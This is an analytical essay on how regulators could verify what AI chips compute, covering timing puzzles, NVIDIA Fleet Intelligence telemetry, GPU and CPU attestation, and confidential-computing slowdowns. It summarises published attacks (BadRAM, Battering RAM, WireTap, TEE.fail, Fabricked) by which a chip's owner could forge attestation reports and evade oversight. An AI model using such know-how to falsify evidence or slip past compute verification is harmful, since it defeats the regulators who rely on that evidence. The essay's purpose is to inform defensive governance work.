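Monfared and colleagues instead assume that neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted, so their method ignores the chip's reports. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh puzzle at an unpredictable moment, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If other work is using the chip, the answer should arrive late.

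One puzzle asks the GPU to find an input whose hash falls below a chosen target. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the GPU can make *r* attempts per second, the average time to a solution is

*T* = 1 / (*p* × *r*)

If *p* is one in a million and *r* is 100,000, the average time is ten seconds. If another job takes half of the GPU's capacity, *r* halves and the average time rises to twenty seconds. Individual times vary widely because the search is random, so the verifier has to average many rounds. Even after 100 rounds, the average would typically be off by about 10%.

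The other three tests measure different resources. One runs a chain of calculations that the GPU must perform in order, which tests sustained sequential work. Another uses large matrix multiplications to occupy the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The third checks whether data are in the GPU's own fast memory, since fetching them from elsewhere takes longer.

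These tests rely on the verifier's own clock and its estimate of how fast the hardware can solve the puzzle. The operator can't change the clock, which is an advantage over NVML. Monfared and colleagues found that the timings responded to competing work and memory pressure, but they call the measurements heuristic indicators and make "no claim of full adversarial resistance".

A late answer may mean that the chip is busy, that other hardware solved the puzzle, or that something has gone wrong. Even if the verifier can conclude that the chip is busy, it can't tell from the delay alone whether the other job is training or inference. The puzzles also use chip time and electricity that a data center operator would rather use to serve customers. They seem better suited to checking a claim that chips are idle or available than a claim that the chips only serve an approved model.

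### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

NVIDIA announced in a press release on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence telemetry software if they are outside the United States. The requirement is meant to combat smuggling by letting customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

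NVIDIA had earlier described the service as optional software that customers would install themselves, and emphasized that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service is free. By the time of the announcement, it covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

Besides identity and location, the agent collects the GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization, memory and errors, along with the host's processor, disk and network use, according to NVIDIA (2026). A cloud dashboard displays the results. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it doesn't change the host's settings. The company has also published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it and check what leaves their machines. The published code is less reassuring to a regulator,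 who still needs evidence that the host is running that code unmodified.

To check identity, the agent requests signed evidence of firmware and configuration from the GPU, and an NVIDIA service compares it with the expected values. The check runs daily by default or when the customer requests it. This attestation is a stronger basis for trust than the ordinary readings, but it works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but cannot attest them. NVIDIA describes the signature as covering this integrity evidence, not the power and utilization readings.

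Location has weaker support in the published documentation. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that customers group machines into "compute zones", such as data centers, states or countries. A newly enrolled machine has no zone until the customer assigns one, so the zone is the customer's own statement of where the machine is. The November announcement doesn't explain how the required service will confirm that location.

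Export-control auditors may be dealing with a customer who has moved the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report on tracking AI chips, told Tavenner in an interview that the researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing the chip's replies to trusted servers met all four criteria. Inventory management tools, the category that Fleet Intelligence most resembles, did not meet the security criterion.

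The requirement could still help BIS. An honest provider can quickly produce an up-to-date inventory, which auditors can compare with sales records to find chips that never enrolled. A smuggled chip would probably be missing from the inventory, since its new owner has no reason to install the agent. The software would mainly show inspectors where to look, and NVIDIA's site inspections could then provide evidence of whether the missing chips are in storage, broken or gone.

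### Which owners telemetry can check

Telemetry works best when a cloud provider is monitoring a tenant. The provider can treat its own monitoring software as the root of trust, so the tenant can evade detection only by disguising its workload, and Rahman and Tajdari's detector catches most disguises. If the detector misses a training job, the job looks like permitted work in the telemetry, though the server's total power use might reveal it. A false alarm is easier to discover because the provider can ask the tenant about the job.

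An operator who controls the software can change the readings before the verifier receives them, so a verifier should treat unprotected telemetry as a self-report. It is still useful with a cooperative company, for tasks such as finding accounting errors or selecting machines for inspection. Crude interference would leave gaps in the data, but so would an ordinary fault. For example, NVIDIA's documentation describes an agent that keeps reporting on other components when DCGM stops working. Plausible false readings would leave no gap, so the verifier would discover them only by comparing them with something the operator doesn't control, such as an independent power measurement.

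If chipmakers built the protections that Rahman and Tajdari propose, telemetry could become much more useful against this operator. An owner with physical access could open the machine and tamper with the chip itself, so the protections must withstand that too. A successful attack on the chip could produce false readings with valid signatures.

When a state backs the owner, the verifier also has to trust the companies that design the sensors, write the firmware and install the signing keys. If the state has influenced one of them, the chip may report false values from the day it leaves the factory, and the telemetry would look normal.

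## Firmware attestation and what it proves

A chip signs its firmware attestation report before the host receives it, so an operator can't change the report unnoticed the way it can change telemetry passing through the host.

Firmware attestation predates AI chips. Many ordinary computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores hashes of the startup software and signs them on request. Under a newer standard, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a device derives its keys from a built-in secret and a hash of the first replaceable code it runs, so it doesn't need a TPM.

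NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to support confidential computing, which means running work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This works only with a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer on the main processor whose memory the host's operating system can't read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate these machines.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

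NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs attest themselves. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. It has six main steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
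2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip runs first. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before starting it, and the GPU stores hashes of what it loaded.
3. The GPU combines the fused secret with firmware hashes to derive a second key, the attestation key. It uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for this new key.
4. The verifier collects the certificates, checks that they lead back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
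5. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report containing the nonce and the hashes, signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the software.

The attestation key depends on the firmware. If someone replaced the firmware used to derive the key, the GPU would produce a different key, and the old certificate wouldn't match it. The device identity key stays the same for the life of the chip.

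A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization, and the H100 uses a chain of five certificates. The attestation certificate identifies the attestation key, and the device identity certificate identifies the chip. The provisioner, model and root certificates are above these in the chain, where "model" refers to the type of GPU. The verifier gets the lowest two certificates from the GPU and the rest from the driver. Since an operator could corrupt the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

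The report has room for 64 measurements. When the GPU adds a measurement *x* to a slot that already holds the value *m*, it doesn't overwrite *m* but stores

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*m* ‖ *x*)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. TPMs do the same. Software that runs later can add to this history, but it can't erase an earlier entry without resetting the chip. Measuring every register and all the memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA chose a smaller set of values that show whether the GPU has loaded the right firmware and set up its protections correctly.

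The signature checks in the second step, known as secure boot, are a separate protection. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that secure boot prevents the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. With attestation, the verifier also learns which signed version is running, so it can reject an old one with a known flaw.

NVIDIA's attestation process follows general standards. The GPU and its driver exchange attestation messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol that also sets up the keys that encrypt traffic between them. In the terms of *RFC 9334*, the GPU's report is evidence, NVIDIA's published hashes are reference values, and its certificates are endorsements, which are statements in which a manufacturer vouches for a device.

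NVIDIA offers an open-source verifier that runs inside the virtual machine. It suits a customer who controls the virtual machine but distrusts the cloud provider hosting it. A regulator may suspect a party that controls both the virtual machine and its host, so the regulator would have to check the attestation reports on its own computers or rely on NVIDIA's remote verification service.

### What a valid report shows

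A valid attestation report is good evidence that the chip is genuine and loaded particular software, but it doesn't by itself show what the chip then computed.

The certificates link the report to one chip that NVIDIA made, and a prover can't create a matching signature without that chip's key. If a regulator receives valid reports from 1,000 different device identities, it can conclude that at least 1,000 genuine chips exist. But the reports don't show where those chips are, or whether the prover has others that it didn't report.

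The GPU's report covers its firmware, driver version and configuration, but not the AI program, which starts in a virtual machine on the CPU. The verifier therefore also needs a report from the CPU. With TDX, Intel's hardware hashes the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the result. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes how the company's remote service checks the two reports together.

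Even together, the two reports only identify the software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the virtual machine contains a backdoor, the processor will still report the machine's hash correctly. The verifier has to know in advance which hashes belong to acceptable software, so somebody it trusts must have examined the code.

Suppose the regulator from the opening example receives a valid report for a virtual machine that contains PyTorch. The report would be the same whether the operator used PyTorch to serve the approved model or to train a new one. It would be much more informative if the virtual machine contained only a server program that had no training code and loaded only the approved weights. The program would have to check the weights itself, because a server usually loads them from storage after the virtual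 machine has started.

The report also describes the start of the work better than the rest of it because, according to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens only once, at startup. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running software could replace the model's weights after the measurement, or divert a request to a different model in the same virtual machine. Researchers have found such flaws in widely used AI libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Unlike a cloud customer, a prover who intends to cheat has a reason to leave them unfixed.

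The operator can also turn off confidential mode with a documented setting that takes effect when the GPU resets. A later attestation report won't cover what the chip did while the mode was off, so a verifier that uses compute accounting would count those chip-hours as unconfirmed, whatever the operator's explanation.

### Adding a record of the work

Several proposals try to extend attestation from the software that was loaded to the computation it performed. In each, a program in the measured virtual machine records its own work, and the hardware signs the record. The verifier can believe the record if it trusts both the hardware and the program.

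*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety testing. An auditor's benchmark and a developer's model run together inside a TEE, so neither party has to reveal its data to the other, and users can check the result. Benchmarks suit this method because they have a clear beginning and end. According to the paper, users still depend on the hardware provider.

*PAL\*M* (2026) covers a wider range of operations on generative models and uses a GPU as well as the main processor. The verifier requests an operation and supplies a fresh challenge and any inputs it chooses to specify, such as a model, a data set or a question for the model. A program in a TDX virtual machine performs the operation, measures it, and adds the H100's attestation. Intel's hardware then signs the combined evidence. This evidence could show, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer.

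Large data sets complicate attestation because they sit on storage that the prover controls and training reads them in random order. An ordinary hash depends on the order of the data, so *PAL\*M* uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. The program can update this hash as it reads each item.

Both proposals require the verifier to trust the program that does the measuring, and in practice everything else in the virtual machine that could interfere with it. For an AI program, that includes large software libraries. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed EVOLVE to reduce the amount of software the verifier must trust. It adds a small monitor to the virtual machine's firmware. A modified compiler rewrites the AI program so that nearly every write to memory, and every jump to an address chosen while the program runs, first goes through the monitor.

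The monitor keeps four flags that record whether the requested operation started, whether it finished, whether any code made a forbidden write, and whether any made a forbidden jump. The hardware signs the flags together with the operation's input and output, and any bad flag invalidates the proof. If a second model in the same virtual machine tried to write the answer, the monitor would block the write and change a flag.

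EVOLVE's monitor adds only 10.9 kilobytes to the firmware, and Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified the functions that make its security decisions. The verifier must still trust the rest of the monitor, the compilers, and Intel's hardware and firmware. In tests, the average request took 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. The largest model needed about 29 megabytes of memory, far less than a modern language model needs. EVOLVE also runs only on the main processor and can't track what a GPU writes to its own memory, so it can't yet verify the work a regulator is most interested in.

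Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a method that takes 518 to 4,200 times as long as the original training, even for logistic regression, a very simple model. Attestation therefore remains attractive, even though the verifier must trust many components.

A record that one job ran correctly doesn't rule out other jobs. To support the claim that a cluster serves only an approved model, the recording program would have to control all the work on each chip, and the verifier would have to account for every period without a record.

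### What current hardware protects

The record can match the computation only if nobody can alter the data or commands on their way to the GPU. Hopper encrypts the traffic between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory, which is hard to tap with common tools because it sits in the same package as the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Hopper mode that assigns eight GPUs to one virtual machine but doesn't encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA made this choice for performance.

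Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. It may also encrypt the GPU's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does, but NVIDIA's 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur doesn't list this among Blackwell's additions, so a verifier shouldn't rely on it without confirmation. NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors.

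Large training runs need many more chips than that, and connections between servers are a weak point. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data must travel through the main processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for confidential H100 machines, versus 40 without the protection. At that speed, exchanging gradients among thousands of chips would be very slow. A standard for connecting devices directly to confidential virtual machines should eventually help, but it needs support from the GPU, the network card and the main processor.

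The protection isn't complete within a server either. Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travel between the virtual machine and an H100. The main control route encrypted the commands but not all of the information about them. An attacker in control of the host could learn when certain operations happened and might be able to reorder, repeat or omit some commands, which would partly undermine the integrity of the work. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They couldn't fully assess the route that carries most AI work because its software is closed source.

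Confidential mode can also conflict with telemetry because, to prevent leaks, it disables the GPU's performance counters and reduces remote management to basic health data. WAVE, which uses detailed counters to check model size, therefore couldn't run in normal confidential mode. A development mode turns the counters back on, and the attestation report shows when that mode is active.

### How much it slows the work

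Signing a report takes little time. The slowdown comes from the encryption that protects the work afterward, and it varies widely with the workload. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an unfavorable case in which one H100 repeatedly swapped models in and out of its memory. Each swap sent a whole model through the encrypted connection, and throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential mode off. The table shows this as a loss, alongside results from the three other benchmarks.

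| Benchmark | Hardware | Work | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Inference | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Inference with frequent model swaps | 31–41% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Well-configured inference | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference with unmodified software | 34–39% lower throughput |
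| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Steps 11–13% longer, or 24% in one 8-bit test |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Inference | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |

The average performance loss across NVIDIA's 14 test configurations was small, about 4%. Only two configurations reached NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance.

The B200 results differ so much because the software can either hide or multiply a fixed delay. Each time the host submits a piece of work to the GPU, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. In one test of a serving program, producing the next piece of text for a batch of users required about 185 submissions:

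185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

The step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and about 6.8 milliseconds with it. Bundling the submissions removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid found that the time per step rose by a factor of 2.41 when the host submitted each piece separately, but by only 1.04 when it submitted the whole step at once. Unmodified software can also make the GPU wait while the host reads each result, but patches can fix this.

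Patches help less with training, where the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. A 13% slowdown adds about 12 days to a 90-day training run. A developer would probably resist that delay unless its competitors faced it too. For inference, the slowdown seems small enough that a regulator could reasonably require confidential mode, provided that the operator can update its software.

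### Trusting the chipmaker and its government

Attestation lets the verifier stop trusting the operator's software, but it has to trust the chipmaker instead. Asad and colleagues list what a user of SEV-SNP assumes about AMD:

- it didn't build a backdoor into the chip
- it keeps its root keys safe
- its security processor has no exploitable flaws in its firmware
- its key service hands out authentic certificates

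Firmware attestation has been described as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. But an attested AI server requires trusting at least two such parties, because the verifier needs reports from both the GPU and the main processor. For the hardware described here, those parties are NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD.

The attestation result depends on NVIDIA alone to install the device's secret, sign the firmware, issue the certificates, report which ones it has revoked, and publish the reference values. Anyone who controlled NVIDIA's signing keys could certify a false device or approve altered firmware. The verifier's checks would still succeed, and revocation would help only after someone discovered the problem.

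Matching hashes show that the GPU loaded the firmware NVIDIA released, but anyone relying on them has to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does. Outsiders can't easily check whether this trust is justified, because most of the code behind confidential computing remains closed, although NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers and of its verifier. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them from the host but left 1,042 fields readable. They asked NVIDIA to explain what those fields do and why they need to stay exposed.

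A manufacturer's good intentions may not be enough if its government can give it secret orders. That government could demand a certificate for a device that isn't genuine, or a signature on firmware that misreports what it loaded. Even if there is no evidence that this has happened, a verifier whose only evidence is the attestation can't distinguish an honest report from a false one produced with the manufacturer's help.

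How much this matters depends on whose chips the verifier is checking. When US export-control officials check NVIDIA chips in a foreign data center, they probably trust NVIDIA more than they trust the chips' owner, so attestation is useful to them. A domestic regulator is in a similar position. But if China had to verify a US data center, it would be checking on the US government using reports from chips designed by US companies. The United States would face the same difficulty with Chinese chips in a Chinese data center. Cankaya's doubt that rival states would trust commercial vendors applies directly to this case.

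The owner of the chips may object as well. A foreign government might worry that NVIDIA, under US pressure, would revoke the certificates of chips in its data centers. The chips could still work outside confidential mode, but they would fail verification, and an honest owner would appear to be cheating. The parties could keep their own copies of the certificates and reference values to avoid depending on NVIDIA's online services, but they would still depend on the secrets NVIDIA put in the chips.

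Joint inspection of the firmware's source code would reduce the risk of a hidden flaw in the software, but not the risk of hidden changes made during manufacture. Even a verifier that trusts every company involved must consider who has physical possession of the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among those that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not protect against, and an owner with its own data center can work on the hardware unobserved for as long as it likes.

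## Attestation when the owner holds the machine

Chipmakers designed commercial TEEs to protect cloud customers from the hosting company's software. Asad and colleagues explain that this company usually has two roles. It runs the host software, which the TEE treats as hostile, and it houses the chips, which chipmakers assume it won't physically attack. A verifier of AI hardware has to distrust the owner in both roles.

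The assumption is reasonable for a cloud provider. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a provider that physically attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. But if a developer secretly trains a model in its own data center, the same company controls the AI program, the virtual machine and the building. It has no customers there who would leave if they learned the attestation was false, and it may gain a great deal from the model.

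### Which physical attacks the designs exclude

TEEs offer some physical protection. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the server's main memory, so a thief who removes a memory module can't simply read its contents. This encryption doesn't cover active tampering with a running machine. Asad and colleagues describe this as a deliberate limit of the architecture that later versions aren't meant to remove, although AMD has begun to reduce it. Intel (2025) points out that it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, four years before researchers exploited them.

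NVIDIA aims to protect against a kind of physical attack that Intel and AMD exclude. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists "basic" physical attacks among the threats that the H100's confidential mode should withstand, including devices that eavesdrop on the PCIe link or the server's main memory, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link, but relies on the protection built into the Intel or AMD processor for main memory. A verifier who read only NVIDIA's document would therefore overestimate the protection of the whole server.

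### Four published attacks

Between December 2024 and October 2025, academic researchers published four physical attacks on these products. Several involve SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects individual programs rather than whole virtual machines. TDX also depends on SGX, because an SGX program signs TDX's attestation reports.

| Attack | Published | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | Consequence for attestation |
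|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC | Physical access, or in some cases control of the system software or firmware updates | Under $10 | False reports that pass verification |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access to the motherboard | $50 | Exposes Intel signing keys; undermines the virtual machines that AMD's reports vouch for |
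| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Physical access | Under $1,000 | A stolen signing key and false reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Stolen signing keys and false reports; also breaks NVIDIA GPU attestation |

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, since an owner who had used it successfully would have no reason to tell anyone.

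The cost for BadRAM comes from The Record's *BadRAM*, and the cost for Battering RAM comes from The Hacker News. The costs for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. These figures cover only equipment, and developing the attacks also took skill and time. A company that owns thousands of AI chips can pay for the equipment and the development work.

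AMD rated BadRAM medium severity in its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* attributes the rating to the high barrier for attackers. Most of that barrier is getting access to the machine, which an owner already has. A verifier can't take such severity ratings at face value, because they are based on an attacker who doesn't already have the machine.

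TEE.fail is the most relevant of the four to AI servers because it affects newer processors and extends to the GPU. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers produced a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation because it depends on the CPU's confidential virtual machine. Only the CPU's report identifies the AI program. If that report can be false, even a genuine GPU report doesn't support any claim about the program.

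Attackers have sometimes been able to undermine attestation with software access alone. Asad and colleagues describe a result, published in May 2026, in which researchers extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors without touching the hardware. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich had disclosed Fabricked, another software-only flaw in AMD's processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it also allowed false attestation reports. AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum version for each series of processor, so a verifier can reject any report that shows an older one.

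### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a single breach

Anyone with a stolen signing key can produce false reports for as long as verifiers accept that key. These reports pass the same checks as accurate ones because their signatures are correct, their certificates lead back to the chipmaker, and they can include the verifier's latest nonce. An ordinary breach, by contrast, exposes whatever is on the machine at the time, and the damage usually stops growing once the attacker loses access.

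The verifier sees nothing wrong until the chipmaker revokes the stolen key's certificate, which the chipmaker can do only once it knows about the theft. Checking 3,000 reports instead of 300 doesn't help, because random sampling works when each check has some chance of detecting a violation, and here that chance is zero.

If a machine has sent a report every day for two years and the verifier then learns that the machine's key was stolen, all 730 reports are suspect unless other evidence shows when the theft took place. The parties to a treaty would have to reopen any compliance findings based on those reports.

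The damage is limited because each processor has its own key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the chipmaker's certificate ties a key to the identifier of one chip, so even a false report carries that identifier. If the verifier expects a different identifier from each server, the owner would have to attack every server whose reports it wanted to falsify. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 servers would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for one technician. This would require planning and perhaps several employees, any of whom might report it, but it wouldn't stop a determined company.

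AMD also offers an alternative signing key for cloud providers that don't want outsiders to recognize individual machines. Its certificates leave out the chip's identifier, so a verifier that needs to tell machines apart would have to refuse reports signed with that key.

### Testing the chipmakers' position

AMD doesn't plan to release fixes for Battering RAM or TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, as it explains in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps the company's earlier exclusion of such attacks. Intel had already declined to issue a CVE, the public catalog entry used to track a flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. However, it recommends an integrity setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors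 as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

This position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing. The chipmakers stated the exclusion in advance, and cloud providers supply much of the missing protection. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, which would make it hard for a stranger to carry out even a $1,000 attack. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected.

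That advice is a problem for AI verification when the prover owns the data center, because the guards work for the prover. They protect the machines from outsiders, including inspectors, but not from their employer. The verifier must find physical protection that the chipmakers do not provide, and the attestation report does not show whether it exists. A rating such as "UpToDate" means that a processor has Intel's latest updates, but it does not rule out tampering.

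The verifier can't expect an update to solve this, either. The Ritual engineer notes that chipmakers can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail by updating microcode, the low-level code they can change on a processor already in use, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. Sakurai agrees that fixing it requires redesigning the encryption circuits. Intel's consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack, but the company discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Sakurai therefore considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for better hardware.

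Some blockchain networks have let strangers contribute servers and relied on attestation to keep these owners honest, even though they could profit from cheating. The WireTap researchers demonstrated their attack against four such networks, and on a test version of one they used a false attestation report to join and obtain a shared secret. They recommended that networks stop trusting arbitrary machines without further permission. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already controlled who could join or began to afterward.

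An AI regulator can't solve the problem by admitting only owners it trusts, because it most needs to check the owners it would turn away.

### Firmware checks and revocation

AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware fix that checks the memory when the server starts. The attestation report shows whether the check succeeded, so a verifier can reject machines that haven't passed it. Less than ten months later, AMD credited the same six researchers with reporting Battering RAM, which also affects SEV-SNP and which AMD did not plan to fix.

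AMD sometimes patches attacks that it excludes from its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack as requiring physical access and falling outside the threat model, but still lists firmware updates against it. AMD's newest report format also shows which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. These details help a verifier keep an honest owner's fleet up to date, but they offer no protection once an owner has stolen the signing key, because the owner can then forge a report showing every fix in place.

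Revocation is the remedy for a stolen key, but it can be slow. Sakurai says somebody first has to report the compromise to the chipmaker, which may then take time to act. The verifier also has to learn of the revocation, and Nertney warns that an offline verifier may rely on outdated revocation data. Treaty parties that avoided NVIDIA's online services would therefore need another quick way to share revocations.

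An honest owner that suspects a theft can reset some Intel processors to give them a new identity. Intel is developing a system in which the owner vouches for each processor by its identity, so a reset would invalidate endorsements of the old identity. But the owner has to perform the reset, so a verifier that suspects the owner of the theft can't rely on it being done.

### Tying a report to a guarded site

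Other proposals try to establish where the machine is. Without that information, a report from a guarded data center looks the same as one from a laboratory equipped to attack the chip.

Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the processor's report with one from the server's TPM. The data center's operator certifies the TPM, which shows that it belongs to a machine in the operator's building. Some measurements of the startup software appear in both reports, and the verifier checks that they match. In the stronger version, for customers who rent a whole physical server, the processor's report also includes a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key. The fingerprint is meant to stop someone from pairing a TPM report from a guarded server with a processor report from another machine.

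The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. In the version for ordinary virtual machines, the cloud provider runs a software TPM and issues its certificate, so the result depends on the provider's integrity. The version for whole servers can tolerate hostile host software. Both assume that nobody in the data center physically tampers with the server, including its processor and TPM.

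Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance of organizations building a shared registry of chip identifiers and locations. When the Ritual engineer reviewed it, only the simplest of its three planned levels was operating. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. The method based on TPMs and a third level with continuous monitoring were still plans. Witnesses have to check each processor individually, which the engineer considers impractical at scale. Inspectors could do the same job for AI verification, but the owner could still tamper with the machine after they left.

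Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler and needs no TPM. An organization reads the identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the processor's report matches one the organization has certified. This adds about five milliseconds, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for obtaining a TPM report. If the organization sells a machine or suspects a compromise, it can revoke the certificate immediately without waiting for the chipmaker.

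TEE Anchor works with TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available. It certifies main processors rather than GPUs, so an AI verifier would still have to confirm that a given GPU is attached to a certified machine.

Both proposals let the verifier learn who keeps the machine, but neither checks the machine for tampering. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines and makes the organization responsible for the physical security of those machines. The verifier therefore has to trust whoever guards the site, and in AI verification that may be the suspect. If the operator in the opening example gave the regulator a TEE Anchor certificate for each of its servers, the regulator would only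 confirm what it already knew, that the operator has those servers.

The proposals become useful when someone other than the owner guards the building. Many companies place their servers in another firm's data center, and that firm could sign the certificates. Its commercial reputation would then support the evidence, as Rezabek and colleagues intend. A treaty could go further and put the machines in a neutral country or under joint guard, though the owner would have to accept foreign staff near its most valuable models.

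A separate guard isn't necessarily independent of the prover's government. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell its customers. According to the review, a cloud provider under such legal pressure could probably be made to cooperate without anyone outside finding out. China would therefore have little reason to accept a US cloud company as the guard of a US developer's chips. The review also suggests that a government could order Intel or AMD to disclose processors' signing keys, but calls this speculative. Nertney says NVIDIA destroys all copies of each H100's private identity key during manufacturing. NVIDIA would then have no key to disclose, but an outside party would have to take its word that the copies were destroyed.

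### How far to rely on attestation

Attestation is strong evidence when the party being checked is a tenant renting the machine, because the tenant can't reach the hardware and the cloud provider has good commercial reasons to protect it. A regulator that trusts the provider but not the tenant should require current firmware, and could ask for a TEE Anchor certificate or a TPM report to confirm that the machine is in the provider's building.

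An operator that controls the software but not the building is a harder case, because software flaws alone have occasionally been enough to produce false reports. Attestation is still worth relying on if a company independent of the operator guards the servers and certifies them itself. The verifier should also watch for new flaws and be prepared to exclude a whole generation of processors when researchers find a flaw that an update can't fix.

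A verifier shouldn't rely on attestation alone once the owner has physical access. The published attacks need inexpensive equipment and little time, and a compromised machine still appears compliant. Attestation can still catch careless violations and outdated software, and it forces a dishonest owner to tamper with machines that an inspector might later examine. The verifier could also have a sample of the recorded work rerun on machines the owner doesn't hold. The Ritual engineer notes that when several operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy.

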